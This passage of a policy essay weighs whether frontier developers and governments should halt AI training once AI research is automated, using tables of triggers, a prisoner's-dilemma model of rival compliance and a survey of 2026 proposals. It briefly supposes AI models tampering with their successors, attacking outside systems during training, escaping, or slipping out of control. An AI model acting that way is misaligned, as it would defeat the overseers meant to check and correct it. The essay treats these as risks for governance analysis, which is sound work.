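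Timing is also a problem, because most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, and research at twice the old pace would make three years' worth of progress in that time. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost immediately by emergency order. However, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as meant for "a serious and immediate danger". A model that was hacking hospitals would clearly qualify. It would be harder to show that a model quietly speeding up research inside a company posed an immediate danger, at least until it was too late for the order to help much.

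Two competing bills would do less about automated research. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act's licensing rule illustrates the second premise, because a company could use an unlicensed model internally indefinitely.

### What a halt would cost

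The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people would wait longer for the benefits of better AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a great many people could die if those cures came a year later. A one-year training halt would probably delay the cures by less than a year, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

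An overly broad halt would hurt safety research. Claude agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem, so a ban on all research with the newest model would remove one of the best tools for making AI safer. The halt should allow safety work. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research agent. Somebody would have to judge such cases, and companies would have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

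Another objection to a halt is that researchers need capable models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. The objection is much weaker now, because current models show many of the behaviours that researchers want to understand. It would become stronger if a halt lasted for years, since researchers might learn most of what they could from existing models and still not know how a more capable one would behave.

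Ending the halt could be dangerous too. Leicht considers it a blunder to stop progress and then resume it in a worse position. Companies might have accumulated chips and better algorithms during the halt, and they would all want to use them at once. Ending the halt in stages, with limits on how fast each company scaled up, could reduce this danger, though companies would find the limits frustrating after months of waiting.

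Governments might also abuse the power to order a halt. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. The risk would be smaller if the trigger and the conditions for resuming were public, and if a company could challenge the decision in court.

Having no plan is also risky. Fist and colleagues expect the public to demand action if automated research starts to cause serious harm, and they fear that politicians would choose a cruder measure, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow research but also take away computers that people could have used for medicine or defence.

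### Which triggers call for a halt

The fourth premise is too strong for the early stages of automated research. While staff can still understand and check what the agents do, monitoring, isolation and a long waiting period together would probably reduce the danger more than a training halt alone, and with fewer drawbacks. They would let safety researchers use the new model, and they would limit the research that a training halt would not cover.

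The case for a training halt is much stronger when staff can no longer check the AI's research work. Isolating the current model won't remove a fault from the next one, and a waiting period helps only if people can use the time to find the fault. If the developer can't show that the next model would be free of tampering, the safe choice is not to train it until the developer can. The halt can naturally end once the developer can again explain how it trains its models and why outsiders should trust the result.

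The table applies the same reasoning to other triggers. "Limits on internal use" includes monitoring, isolation and waiting periods.

| Trigger | Safeguards on release | Limits on internal use | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps with known weapons or cyberattacks, and its weights are secure | Needed | Useful against malicious staff | Beside the point |
| Dangerous capability that no safeguard can contain | Needed: no release | Needed | Needed, ideally before a model gains the capability |
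| Developer can't protect its next model from theft | Beside the point | Useful, if they include better security | Needed until security improves |
| Open-weight models are close behind | Useful for a limited time | Beside the point | Useful only if it covers all frontier developers |
| Model attacks outside systems during training | Beside the point | Needed | Needed for the training involved |
| Automated research that staff can still check | Useful against later misuse | Needed | Useful if the limits are not ready |
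| Automated research that staff can no longer check | Useful against later misuse | Needed | Needed, together with limits on internal use |
| Small group has secret access to a much stronger model | Beside the point | Needed, with outside auditors | Useful to stop its lead from growing |

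## Whether rival developers and states would agree to this trigger

A company that halts alone loses ground to its competitors, so a halt over automated research would work much better if all the companies agreed to it. They may be reluctant to agree, because automated research is worth more to them than the abilities that set off most misuse triggers.

### What rivals have in common

If a terrorist made a pathogen with a model's help, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American and Chinese governments would all be worse off, whichever company had built the model. A company that dropped its filters might win a few customers, but its own staff could catch the disease. Rivals therefore have good reason to keep terrorists from getting this kind of help, and even to warn each other about new jailbreaks.

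This shared interest doesn't extend to weapons that governments want for themselves. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Two governments could agree to keep a hacking model from criminals while each continued to use one.

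The companies openly want automated research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. A halt at that threshold would stop OpenAI just as it succeeded and take away the tool most likely to put it ahead.

Staff at rival companies share the fear behind this trigger. In the July letter on pacing, they warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed too. But the signatories asked only for the tools to slow down and did not promise to stop.

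### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have both crossed the threshold, and each can halt or continue. If both halt, each gets 3 points, because the world is safer and neither has fallen behind the other. If both continue, each gets 1. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows one developer's points.

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 3 | 0 |
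| Developer continues | 4 | 1 |

If neither side can see what the other is doing, each does better by continuing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other halts and 1 instead of 0 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get 1, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if they both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If two rivals can observe each other's training, each can promise to halt for as long as the other does. Neither can then gain an advantage by continuing alone, because the other would notice and restart. Each therefore chooses between a shared halt, worth 3 points, and a race, worth 1, so both halt.

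Real inspections would catch some cheating and miss some. Let P be the prize for continuing in secret, and let q be the chance that the rival finds out in time to restart before it has lost much. A cheat gets 1 point if it is caught and P if it isn't, or q + (1 − q)·P on average. Halting is better if that comes to less than 3, which means

q > (P − 3) / (P − 1)

| Prize for continuing in secret | Chance of detection needed |
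|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |

The first row roughly describes the case where AI could help terrorists get weapons. Each side gains less from cheating than from cooperating, so an agreement could last without inspections as long as each side expected the other to keep it.

As automation speeds up AI research, a secret programme makes more progress in the same number of months. Inspections that were adequate when the agreement began might not be adequate later, and inspectors already have trouble telling research agents from agents that serve customers. Rivals would probably find it easier to keep an agreement with an early trigger, when a secret programme would still gain them little.

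The more a developer fears losing control of its AI, the less it expects to gain by continuing. Suppose it values winning at 10 points and thinks that continuing carries a 10% chance of losing control. If it counts losing control as −10, continuing is still worth 8, and the rival needs a 71% chance of catching it to deter it. If it counts losing control as −100, continuing is worth −1, and it would rather halt even if nobody were watching. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether inspections were necessary because one feared losing control more.

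### Promises that depend on competitors

In June 2026 Anthropic took a position much like the conditional promise in the game. It wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were reliable ways to verify this. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever kept going could take the lead.

Anthropic's word "expects" is weaker than a promise, and the company didn't name a capability that would start the pause. Two companies could also sincerely hold this position and keep training for years, each waiting for the other to stop. They would need a date or trigger that made them stop at the same time.

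OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level for self-improvement, but the company may relax this requirement if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

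The clause dates from April 2025. It still seems to be in force, pending the planned revision, because OpenAI applied the same framework to Astra in September 2026.

The clause makes some sense for weapons, because OpenAI's filters prevent less harm once a competitor's unguarded model offers the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for automated research, because a second company with a runaway research programme adds a second chance of losing control and gives the first company a reason to hurry. On a strict reading, the condition about overall risk should rarely allow OpenAI to relax a halt triggered by automated research, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

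The clause also applies only when a competitor *releases* a system. A rival could automate its research in private without releasing anything, and OpenAI might not know. If OpenAI followed the wording, it would have to stay halted while the rival pulled ahead, and a company seems unlikely to do this for long.

Even so, OpenAI's rule is a better basis for a shared halt than Anthropic's position, because no developer would stop first if they all followed Anthropic's. If they all followed a rule like OpenAI's, they would stop at the threshold and stay stopped until one of them broke the rule.

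In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated goal.

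This is a real trigger. It depends on the model's score, regardless of whether people or agents improved it, so it avoids the question of how much of the research AI did.

Davidmanheim objects that the scores aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total error of 9. If the first splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the second splits it into 15, their errors per token are 0.75 and 0.6, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring the error per character would fix this, and Pachocki said he wanted other measurements as well. But the example shows how a technical choice could decide which company has to stop.

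Companies may also need permission to make such an agreement, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies also haven't settled on how they would use an exemption. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

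Besides giving permission, governments could change companies' incentives and help with monitoring, as OpenAI wants them to. In the game, deterring cheating when the prize is 10 takes a 78% chance of detection. If a government also fined a caught cheat 8 points, a 41% chance would be enough. That seems achievable within one country, but the United States can't fine a laboratory in Beijing.

### Pausing first, and Plan S

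The AI Futures Project doesn't want to wait for a trigger. In his reply to Amodei, Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

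Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei wants coordination with China too, but Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown could probably achieve most of what is needed.

A country that pauses first is gambling that its rival will follow. In the original game, it gets 1 point if it keeps racing, 3 if it pauses and its rival follows, and 0 if it pauses and its rival doesn't, so pausing first is worthwhile when the chance of being followed is better than one in three. The AI Futures Project's plan needs a lower chance than that, though still somewhat above zero, because the United States would restart if the talks failed. But the United States couldn't wait long for an answer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,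 estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

A paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains the draft agreement that Lifland calls Plan S. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until it could be built safely, which could take decades.

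Under Plan S, the coalition would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, the coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

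These limits have no capability trigger. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, so they treat automation as a deadline for the halt. Inspectors therefore don't have to argue about whether a company's research has doubled in speed. But the deadline is much closer now than when they wrote. They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, and warned that further advances could make it less effective.

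They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would forgo some benefits of AI, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't yet exist. China and the United States would have to get every other country to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions, because otherwise the next country could probably catch up in a couple of years.

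### The statements of September 2026

Other governments have asked for much less. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, calls for mandatory testing before deployment and common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, were not on the published list of signatories.

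Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting between states. The leaders don't say which capabilities would count or what the states should do after they meet. A meeting might be soon enough for a weapons threshold if the developer kept the model contained in the meantime, but a threshold for automated research could be a bad point at which to start talks, because progress would already be speeding up.

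Three days later, a group of civil-society organisations asked for something closer to a trigger. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The signatories complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to turn these limits into a common, independently verified threshold. Under the proposal, an authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those they use internally.

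Choosing the common threshold would itself be contentious. The companies' own thresholds differ widely, and each company would have a reason to prefer one it was still far from crossing.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) speaks for the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, and wants immediate limits on self-improvement. He also wants countries to invest in hardware for verifying a future deal that includes both the United States and China, which the game suggests they lack.

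| Proposal | What would start the halt | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other frontier developers verifiably stopping; no capability named | Left open |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Fully automated AI research | Adequate safeguards, or possibly a competitor's release |
| Pachocki's common limits | A shared score, based partly on perplexity | A stated advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
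| AI Futures Project | Nothing further: pause now | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely, or failed talks with China |
| Plan S | The agreement taking effect | Solutions to the catastrophic risks |
| Heads of state and government | No halt; a crossed threshold starts a meeting | Does not apply |
| Civil-society statement | A common threshold for self-improvement, though the limit may stop short of a halt | Evidence that it can be done safely |
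| Future of Life Institute | Nothing further: limit self-improvement now | Research that makes it safe |

### Who gains from a pause

Many people suspect that a leading company asks for a pause because it would benefit from one. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage. They add that by publishing figures as a warning, Anthropic also advertises its technology to investors. They cite similar criticism from the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and the analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether it wanted to halt its competitors' progress or gain time for itself.

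The suspicion that a rule would protect the leading developer is more convincing about speed limits, which Amodei favours, than about halts. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If frontier training halts for six months, the second company can keep working until it catches up, whereas a speed limit that slows both equally keeps the leader ahead. Amodei counts it as a benefit that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is a sensible way to persuade American companies, but a Chinese reader could reasonably take it as a reason to refuse.

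A halt could favour the leader too, if it continued research in secret and used the results in training afterwards. Even unfounded suspicion can wreck an agreement, because a Chinese developer that expects Anthropic to cheat will see no benefit in halting and will continue. It would help if an independent body chose the threshold and judged when a company had crossed it, since the leader could no longer choose a threshold that suited it. Scher and colleagues go further and would let the United States and China each carry out their own checks.

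The Fudan researchers don't propose a trigger of their own. They doubt that a company-led pause could work without states to enforce it, and they think no state is inclined to restrict itself. They also note that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on its classified networks. It seems very unlikely that the Pentagon would let Chinese inspectors examine those networks.

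The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use it to report that a group of agents had escaped, but would be much less likely to disclose that its best laboratory had just automated its research.
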